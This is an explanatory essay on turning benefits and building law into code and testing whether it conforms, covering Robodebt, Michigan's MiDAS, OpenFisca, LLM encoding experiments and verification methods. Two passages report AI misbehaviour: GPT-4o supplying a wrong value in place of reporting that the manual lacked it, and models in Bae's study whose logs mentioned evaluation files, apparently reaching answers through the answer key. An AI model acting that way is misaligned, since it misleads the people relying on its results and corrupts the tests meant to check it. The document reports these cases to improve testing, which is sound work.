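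Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked agencies to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Outsiders could then look for translation errors by comparing the code with the law. Publication might have done less to stop Robodebt, because critics were already questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging by the end of 2016 and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Two other recommendations address doubts about legality more directly by requiring budget proposals to state whether they need a change in the law and to include any legal advice on the question.

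### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. State law let the agency recover overpayments, but it could impose fraud penalties, of up to four times the overpayment, only on people who had intentionally given false information. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they differed. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system could issue a fraud finding without human review. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

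The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, also alleged that MiDAS spread quarterly earnings evenly over the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have hidden income, much as in Robodebt. But Robodebt treated a missing reply as evidence that the person owed money, while MiDAS treated it as evidence that the person had lied.

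Claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. When it later reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. By then the state had taken money from many people's wages and tax refunds. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state.

MiDAS is harder to classify than Robodebt or CBMS. Several contractors helped the agency build it, and they disputed who was responsible for the faults. It was a translation error if the contractors left out a check on intent that the agency had asked for, but if the agency decided that a mismatch and no reply were enough, it adopted an unlawful rule. A written specification that links each condition to its clause would make it easier to tell which happened, because a missing link for "intentionally"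 would show where the condition was dropped.

### A rule missing from OpenFisca

In France, researchers found an error in benefits software without waiting for complaints. French public calculators have used OpenFisca, which is open source, to estimate what a household can claim. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits in Catala, they compared their version with OpenFisca's and found that OpenFisca lacked one of the rules. A household that relied on the estimate might not have applied for money it was due, and would have had no letter or decision to challenge.

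The comparison was possible because two teams had encoded the same law separately and one could examine the other's code. Outsiders could not have made such a comparison in Colorado, where the decision tables were not public. In early 2025, they could not have made one anywhere in the United States, because no government agency published its eligibility code as open source.

### Georgetown's experiments with SNAP and Medicaid

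That observation about American agencies comes from *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), in which Kennan, Singh and colleagues at Georgetown University tested whether language models could help turn benefits policy into software. They used Medicaid and SNAP (formerly food stamps) policies from seven states. The tests ran from June 2024 to February 2025, so all the models are very old by late 2026.

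| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | ChatGPT, Gemini, GPT-4o | 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for current, state-specific answers; 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness |
| Summarize rules from official manuals | GPT-4o | 4.2 to 5.0 for accuracy; 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness |
| Fill in a template of rules | GPT-4o | Income and asset limits all wrong without the manuals, all right with them |
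| Write a program for one SNAP rule | GPT-4o | Best of three programs partly correct |

In the first two tasks, the models omitted information more often than they got it wrong. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, so they may have missed some errors. The chatbots were weakest on income limits, which change regularly and differ between states, and they gave wrong figures as confidently as right ones.

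Giving GPT-4o the manual did not ensure that it used the right part. When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, it listed being 53 to 59 years old and volunteering for a work program. These conditions appear to come from a passage about the work program, which the software had retrieved instead of the general rules. A program built from that answer would have turned away most eligible households.

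The third task was the most successful. People wrote a template listing the rules to look for, such as the income limit for each family size, and GPT-4o filled in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. With the manuals, it got everything right except for one category in each state. The documents the researchers supplied for Georgia left out how long a household has before it must renew, and GPT-4o gave a wrong value instead of reporting that it could not find one. Because people wrote the template, the high scores show only that the model could find values for rules they had already identified, not that it would notice a rule missing from the list.

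For the fourth task, GPT-4o wrote a Python program to decide whether someone in Georgia had to register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers gave it a policy excerpt that they had checked for completeness, and tried three kinds of prompt:

- A short prompt produced a program that could crash, because it used a person's school status without ever asking for it.
- A detailed prompt, which told the model to list the inputs, define how they related and write test cases, gave the best program. Its results were still only partly correct, and it had thresholds written into the code, where they would be easy to overlook when the policy changed.
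- A series of prompts asked for a summary, then an outline of the logic, then the program. The program did not run.

The three-step method lost exceptions. The summary stated that people aged 51 to 59 had to register, but omitted the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline had the opposite problem: it exempted all caregivers without checking whether they cared for a young child or an incapacitated person. Each step used only the previous step's output, so the model could not recover what the summary had omitted. Giving it the original excerpt at every step might have helped.

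Citron described these kinds of error in Colorado, and the simplified work rule closely resembles the shortcut Citron expected programmers to take with the three-month limit. The trial covered only one rule in one state, and the researchers had no test cases written by policy experts. Newer models probably write fewer programs that crash, but code that runs can still be wrong, as in the tests by Dou and colleagues.

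Having lawyers write the rules addresses one cause of the Colorado errors. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (Perron and Logie, 2024), a lawyer who programs encoded Canada's legal definition of "navigable water", and a government drafter of legislation checked the lawyer's choices. They revised the code after comments from other lawyers and subject experts. They found their encoding accurate, while ChatGPT's answers about the same definition contained significant errors. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the encoding, because the same two people interpreted the law, wrote the code and judged the results.

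### Types of failure

| Failure | Colorado | Robodebt | MiDAS | OpenFisca | GPT-4o at Georgetown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | Income limits for cancer patients | Equal income in every fortnight | A mismatch can count as fraud | None reported | SNAP applicants must be 53 to 59 |
| Omitted rule or exception | Drug convictions count only after misuse of food stamps | None central to the scheme | Fraud must be intentional | One family-benefits rule | Exemptions for unfit people and caregivers |
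| Wrong default | Denial notices sent while checks were pending | No reply means a debt | No reply means fraud | None reported | A guess when the manual lacks the answer |
| Missing appeal | Notices without reasons | Appeals did not stop the scheme | Notices in unused accounts | No decision to appeal | Not tested |
| Stale version | Late cost-of-living changes | None reported | None reported | None reported | Outdated income limits |

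Developers can look for most of these failures before anyone is affected. A two-way check between clauses and code, like the one in *Beyond Similarity*, can expose invented and omitted rules if it covers every condition. Testers can check defaults by submitting a case with no reply or a missing record and seeing what the program decides. Developers can catch stale rules by recording a start and end date for each value, along with any transitional provisions.

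An appeal can stop a wrong decision from being repeated in thousands of other cases. For that to happen, the notice has to state which rule and facts produced the result. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months, and could hardly have worked out which decision to challenge. Someone also has to apply the outcome of a successful appeal to everyone the rule affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bringing them to senior officials' attention. A software team can do the equivalent by treating each successful appeal as a bug report, correcting the rule and rerunning the old cases.

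## Measuring whether behavior conforms to a standard

An appeal exposes an error only after a program has applied it to somebody. Developers can look for errors earlier using several methods, which differ in what they compare. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a mistake in the ramp clause that it could miss.

| Method | What it compares | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
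| Valid syntax | Code with the grammar of its language | The word "necessary" is missing |
| Similarity to a reference encoding | Code with an expert's code | One digit differs, so the limit is 1:10 instead of 1:12 |
| LLM judge | Clause with code, as a model reads them | "Necessary" is missing, but the judge has just read it in the clause |
| Translation back into prose | Clause with a description of the code | The rise limit is wrong, but the description mentions only "a short rise" |
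| Metamorphic tests | The program's answers to related cases | The basic limit is 1:10 for every ramp |
| Equal outcomes over all inputs | The program's verdicts with a reference encoding's | Both encodings misread "such slopes" |
| Expert review | Clause with code or verdicts, as a specialist reads them | The specialist overlooks the section that extends the limit to curb ramps |
| Independent records | The program's verdicts with decisions other people made | Inspectors made the same mistake |

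### Valid syntax and similar code

A compiler checks code against the rules of a programming language and has no access to the standard. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 87.2 percent compiled, but only 57.7 percent were faithful. Access to Lean's error messages raised both rates, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

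A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what was intended, because the specification may be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs in which the specification, written in the language Dafny, doesn't match the requirement, and every one passes Dafny's verifier.

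Comparing the code with an expert's version at least checks it against someone's reading of the text, but similar code can behave very differently. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 write decision programs from Dutch environmental law and compared them with the programs behind a government website where people check whether they need a permit. Each program is a network of questions and decision tables, and the similarity score compares the paths through the two networks.

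The generated rules on wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 to the experts' rules but gave the same answer for only 30 percent of inputs. The rules on alarm installations had a similarity of only 0.37 but gave the same answer for every input. About half of the steps in the experts' programs only passed a value along unchanged, and GPT-5.1 sensibly left most of these out. Vernie and Grabmair found the same weak link between structural similarity and matching answers when they compared encodings with one another.

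### LLM judges and translation back into prose

Asking a model to judge whether a formalization matches its clause takes little effort and requires no reference encoding. In *Beyond Compilation*, the judge agreed with human reviewers 91.5 percent of the time. Such a judge becomes less useful as the systems it grades improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, and a later review attributed only four of those rejections to translation errors.

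Seeing the clause may also bias how a judge reads the code. Amster and colleagues tested this with 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal statement, in four languages. About a third were rewrites that kept the meaning, such as by adding a double negation, so a judge could not do well just by spotting edits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 80 and 84 when it saw both texts together. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing would give about 50.

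One tool uses two models to check whether a formal statement matches a requirement. The first describes the statement in plain English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that description with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, and the description showed that the code removed the last one. This method scored between 88 and 93. When the first model could see the requirement, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the mismatches, probably because the model based its description partly on the requirement.

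The advantage is smaller than those scores suggest. A single call that received the same hints about harmless rewrites scored 83 to 89. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of the tool that also showed the judge the code did almost no better than a single call with hints. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the tool missed 12 percent of mismatches, while the single call with hints missed 4 percent.

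In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalizes a rule, translates the result into English, and formalizes that English in a separate call. A solver then checks whether the two formalizations are equivalent. In tests of two models on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, 45 to 67 percent of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the subject. After each model diagnosed and repaired its failures, 79 to 86 percent passed.

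One of the researchers then read 25 formalizations without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that failed. The other eight failures were false alarms about the original formalization, since the meaning changed only in the later steps. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

The solver check has a serious gap. If the first formalization of the ramp clause omits "necessary", the English description and the second formalization will omit it too, so the two formalizations will match. Developers should therefore also compare the English description with the original clause, as Amster and colleagues do.

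### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any single case. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two US taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind. The blind taxpayer gets a larger deduction and so must not owe more than the other.

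Two such relations for the ramp clause are:

- Making a ramp gentler, with all the other facts unchanged, never turns a pass into a fail.
- Changing an existing site to a new one never turns a fail into a pass.

The second relation exposes the faulty rule that allowed a 1:4 ramp in a new hospital, because that rule rejects an unnecessary 1:9 ramp at an existing site but accepts the same ramp in a new building.

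A program can satisfy simple relations and still be wrong everywhere. In the tax example, a single person who earns $20,000 owes $2,168, which is 10 percent of the first $11,600 and 12 percent of the rest. A program that applied a flat 12 percent would charge $2,400, but it would pass the obvious test because it would still charge higher earners more. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues propose comparing rates of change as well. The formula printed in their paper would not catch the flat tax, because it requires only that two rates differ by less than 12 percentage points, and equal rates meet that requirement. A test with incomes on both sides of the bracket boundary would catch it, since another $1,000 of income should add $100 of tax below $11,600 and $120 above it. Their testing agent also uses tests of this kind.

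Metamorphic tests can reveal outdated rules. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such tests exposed errors in an open-source tax program after the law changed. The results are harder to interpret when the input is prose, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three older language models. About 62 percent of the 937 apparent failures checked by hand were real.

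### Equal outcomes over all inputs

If a reference encoding exists, the developer can run it and the generated program on the same inputs and count how often their verdicts match. Graus did this for 58 of the Dutch programs, using every combination of their possible inputs, 13,080 in all. GPT-5.1, which is old by late 2026, wrote each program five times from different examples. The generated programs matched the experts' on 51 to 53 percent of inputs on average. For a third of the programs, the best of the five versions matched the experts' on every input.

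The average is hard to interpret. Of the 24 reference programs that determine which rules apply to an activity, 17 contained a placeholder and always gave the same result. Excluding those 17 raised the group's agreement from 43 to 57 percent. The measure gives rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones. This helps find errors in rarely used exceptions, but it means the percentage doesn't estimate how many people would get a wrong answer. Graus also supplied the list of inputs, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have worked out which facts matter.

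When there are too many inputs to test individually, a solver can search for cases where the programs differ, as in the comparison of EU encodings. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade rules about who may access which data. Rules that a model wrote directly from the requirements were equivalent to the reference in 132 of 200 cases. The number rose to 178 when a reviewer first approved a small formal version of each requirement and the model then wrote rules to match it.

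Equivalence still depends on the vocabulary. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets band members download a new album. They point out that if the data identifies people only as "band members", members of any band can download it, not just the musician's, and no later check can detect this.

### Expert review

A specialist can compare the code or its verdicts with the standard and notice that the vocabulary is wrong. The clinicians who reviewed the NICE rules this way found qualifiers missing from code that ran normally. Amster and colleagues mention another benchmark whose developers read their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and a further sixth were poor translations of the task.

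People overlook errors, as Wiles did with three faulty translations, and trained coders can disagree about the same statute. Reviewers will probably catch more if they decide a set of cases before they see the program's verdicts, because a surprising verdict is easier to notice than a condition missing from the code. But a specialist who works from the same text may misread it the same way the programmer did, and detecting that requires evidence from someone else.

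### The Korean company records

Bae used such evidence in a November 2026 study. Korean law gives small and medium enterprises advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and listed companies state in each annual report whether they have this status. The study compares these statements with the results of a program that Bae wrote based on the law. The data cover 10,901 annual reports from 1,677 companies between 2015 and 2023.

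The main test is whether a company's average revenue is below a ceiling for its industry. A company that outgrows the ceiling keeps its status for a three-year grace period. The revenue test replaced older limits on employees and capital in 2015, and a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 31, 2018. That provision is in the addenda rather than the main text. The addenda are a list at the end that includes provisions from earlier amendments long after they have expired.

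Adding the transitional provision raised the program's agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent in the years 2015 to 2017. Using the wrong revenue ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, 3.5 percent of the size decisions changed, and overall agreement on size rose from 85.3 to 85.8 percent. A developer who checked only for the right edition of the table would have missed the larger problem, the omitted transitional provision.

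The transitional provision is also the contested rule on which the companies' statements mostly supported one reading. The provision doesn't specify whether a company that is still too large when its protection ends can then claim the ordinary grace period. Bae's program treats such a company as ineligible, which is consistent with about two-thirds of the relevant statements.

Bae then had language models write the program from different selections of the law, and graded the results twice. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

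| Law given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bae's selection | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Someone who graded only against Bae's program would conclude that the best method was nearly perfect and led the three main provisions by 2.1 points. Against the companies' statements, it led by 0.6 points.

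Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable. Bae's program agrees with the statements 89.1 percent of the time. If a generated program departs from it at random, the departure creates a disagreement with the statements 89.1 percent of the time and removes one the other 10.9 percent. The lead should therefore shrink to

0.891 − 0.109 ≈ 0.78

of its original size, or about 1.6 points. It shrank much further, which suggests that part of the lead came from copying Bae's interpretation even where the companies' statements contradict it. Bae calls this analysis exploratory. The comparison planned in advance found no selection of provisions that was better across all four models tested.

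### When the records themselves are wrong

Past decisions show what people did, which may not be what the rules required. The Korean companies assessed their own status, and some may have misread the law. Most of the companies whose statements contradicted Bae's reading of the transitional provision had repeated the previous year's sentence word for word. Bae gives more weight to companies that reported losing their status, because they had nothing to gain from saying so.

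Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn records into data. An audit found that about 2 percent of Bae's labels were wrong. Correcting them lowered overall agreement only from 89.2 to 89.1 percent, but it turned a nearly even split on the disputed provision into a clear majority.

In the worst case, an organization's records contain the error that a test should find. A program graded against Colorado's benefit decisions in 2005 would have scored well by denying Medicaid to cancer patients because of their income. An inspector's records may likewise include ramps with a slope of 1:11 that nobody measured.

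Records are best for finding cases to investigate. Bae examined 60 of the 1,183 disagreements. About a third of those 60 were attributed to a test of companies' independence that the program omits, and about a quarter to grace periods that probably began before the data did. Neither kind shows that the company was wrong. Decisions that a court or tribunal has reviewed deserve more weight than routine ones.

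### Why average accuracy misleads

Two systems with similar accuracy can cause very different harm. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, tested four chatbots on 26 yes-or-no statements about a treatment that keeps the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. The models answered from memory. Two people each put every statement to each model nine times without instructions and nine times with the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist." (An endodontist treats the inside of teeth.) The error analysis uses only the answers that one of them collected, and the table shows three of its eight results.

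| Model | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no role | 19 of 126 (15.1%) | 0 of 108 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no role | 2 of 126 (1.6%) | 4 of 108 (3.7%) | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is an endodontist | 2 of 126 (1.6%) | 11 of 108 (10.2%) | 5.6% |

A wrong approval could mean preserving tissue that is already dead, and a wrong refusal could mean an unnecessary root canal. GPT-5 made 19 errors, all wrong approvals. Gemini with the role made 13, of which 2 were wrong approvals and 11 were wrong refusals. Gemini looks better if all errors are equally harmful, but GPT-5 does less harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong approval. Someone who knows the patients has to estimate that ratio. These models are old by late 2026, and the apparent effect of the role on Gemini was not statistically significant.

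Wrongly approving a ramp can leave a building for decades with an entrance that some wheelchair users cannot use. Wrongly rejecting one usually leads to a redesign, but the owner of a cramped old building may then never build a ramp.

Rare clauses also have little effect on an average. If the exception for steep ramps decides one case in 100, a program that ignores it gets 99 percent of cases right while failing every case the exception decides. A program can also reach correct verdicts through the wrong steps, as the pathway costs for clinical guidelines showed.

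A score describes a model only as it was during the test. Güngör Us and colleagues found stable accuracy over three days, but they used public websites, where a company can change the model without notice, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 between March and April 2026. Terragni recommends rerunning metamorphic tests whenever the model or prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate has shifted.

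### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program makes no errors in *n* tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the developer needs enough tests that a program with a 1 percent failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

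To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs 299 tests without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs 473 tests in total. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 tests without an error.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the cases the program will handle in use, and that the answer key is right. Repeating a question doesn't produce an independent draw. GPT-5's 19 wrong approvals could have come from as few as three dental statements, so 234 answers to 26 statements give a developer much less information than answers to 234 different ones. Deliberately difficult cases help a developer find faults, but they can't support a claim about the failure rate in use.

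The bound also applies only to the mix of cases sampled. If an exception matters in one of every 100 cases, a random sample of 299 ramps would include about three that depend on it, with a 5 percent chance of including none. A claim about the exception requires a separate sample of ramps that depend on it.

### A test plan for the ramp clause

Before testing, the developer records the edition of the standard, the version of the code and the version of any model that reads drawings or survey notes. The answer key should be stored where the model can't open it. Bae discarded a first round of tests because 33 of 78 logs mentioned evaluation files. On one set of questions in that round, a model that had received no legal text gave the correct revenue ceiling every time. After Bae isolated the model, it did so 60 percent of the time.

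For the fixed cases, an accessibility specialist writes the expected results before anyone runs the program. All the ramps are on accessible routes, and a steeper slope is necessary only where the table shows this.

| Case | Expected result | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| New building, slope exactly 1:12 | Pass | Limit rounded to 0.083 |
| New building, 1:4 | Fail | Exception encoded as the whole rule |
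| Existing site, 1:10, rise 150 mm, necessary | Pass | "Less than" instead of "at most" |
| Existing site, 1:10, rise 160 mm, necessary | Fail | Rise limit missing |
| Existing site, 1:7, rise 50 mm, necessary | Fail | Ban above 1:8 missing |
| Existing site, 1:10, rise 5 inches, 72 inches of space | Fail | "Necessary" missing |
| Existing site, 1:10, rise 150 mm, space not recorded | Ask for the measurement | Missing fact treated as yes or no |
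| Existing site, 1:9, rise 70 mm, 700 mm of space | Refer to a person | Hidden choice between two readings |
| Existing site, 1:10, rise 152 mm, necessary | Refer to a person | Hidden choice of units, since 152 mm is under 6 inches but over 150 mm |

The developer generates thousands of related ramp cases and checks the two relations given earlier. The developer also checks that adding space at an existing site, without changing the proposed ramp, never turns a fail into a pass. Lowering the rise would be a poor test because a 1:12 ramp might then fit, making the steeper slope unnecessary.

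A second programmer encodes the clause without seeing the first version, and a solver searches for ramps on which the two encodings give different results. The specialist decides each of those cases.

To test whether the system extracts facts correctly, the developer gives it real survey notes, including some with phrases such as "landings deducted", and someone checks the measurements it extracts against the site. The developer scores this step separately so that a wrong measurement is not mistaken for a faulty rule.

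To bound wrong approvals at 1 percent, the developer draws a random sample of 299 ramps from recent projects, choosing only from ramps that the specialist has found to violate the clause. The program must reject all of them. The developer uses another 299 compliant ramps to test for wrong refusals. Steep ramps at existing sites need their own samples. If only 40 violations of that kind are available, rejecting all 40 shows only that the rate of wrong approvals is below about 7 percent.

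The developer compares the program's verdicts with past inspection reports, complaints and settlements from several cities. The specialist examines every disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the program.

The fixed and related cases take little time to run, so the developer can repeat them every night and after each change to the standard, the code or the model. If the program wrongly approves a ramp from a random sample, the developer can fix the fault and add that ramp to the fixed cases. The developer then has to draw a new sample, because the program has been adjusted to fit the old one.
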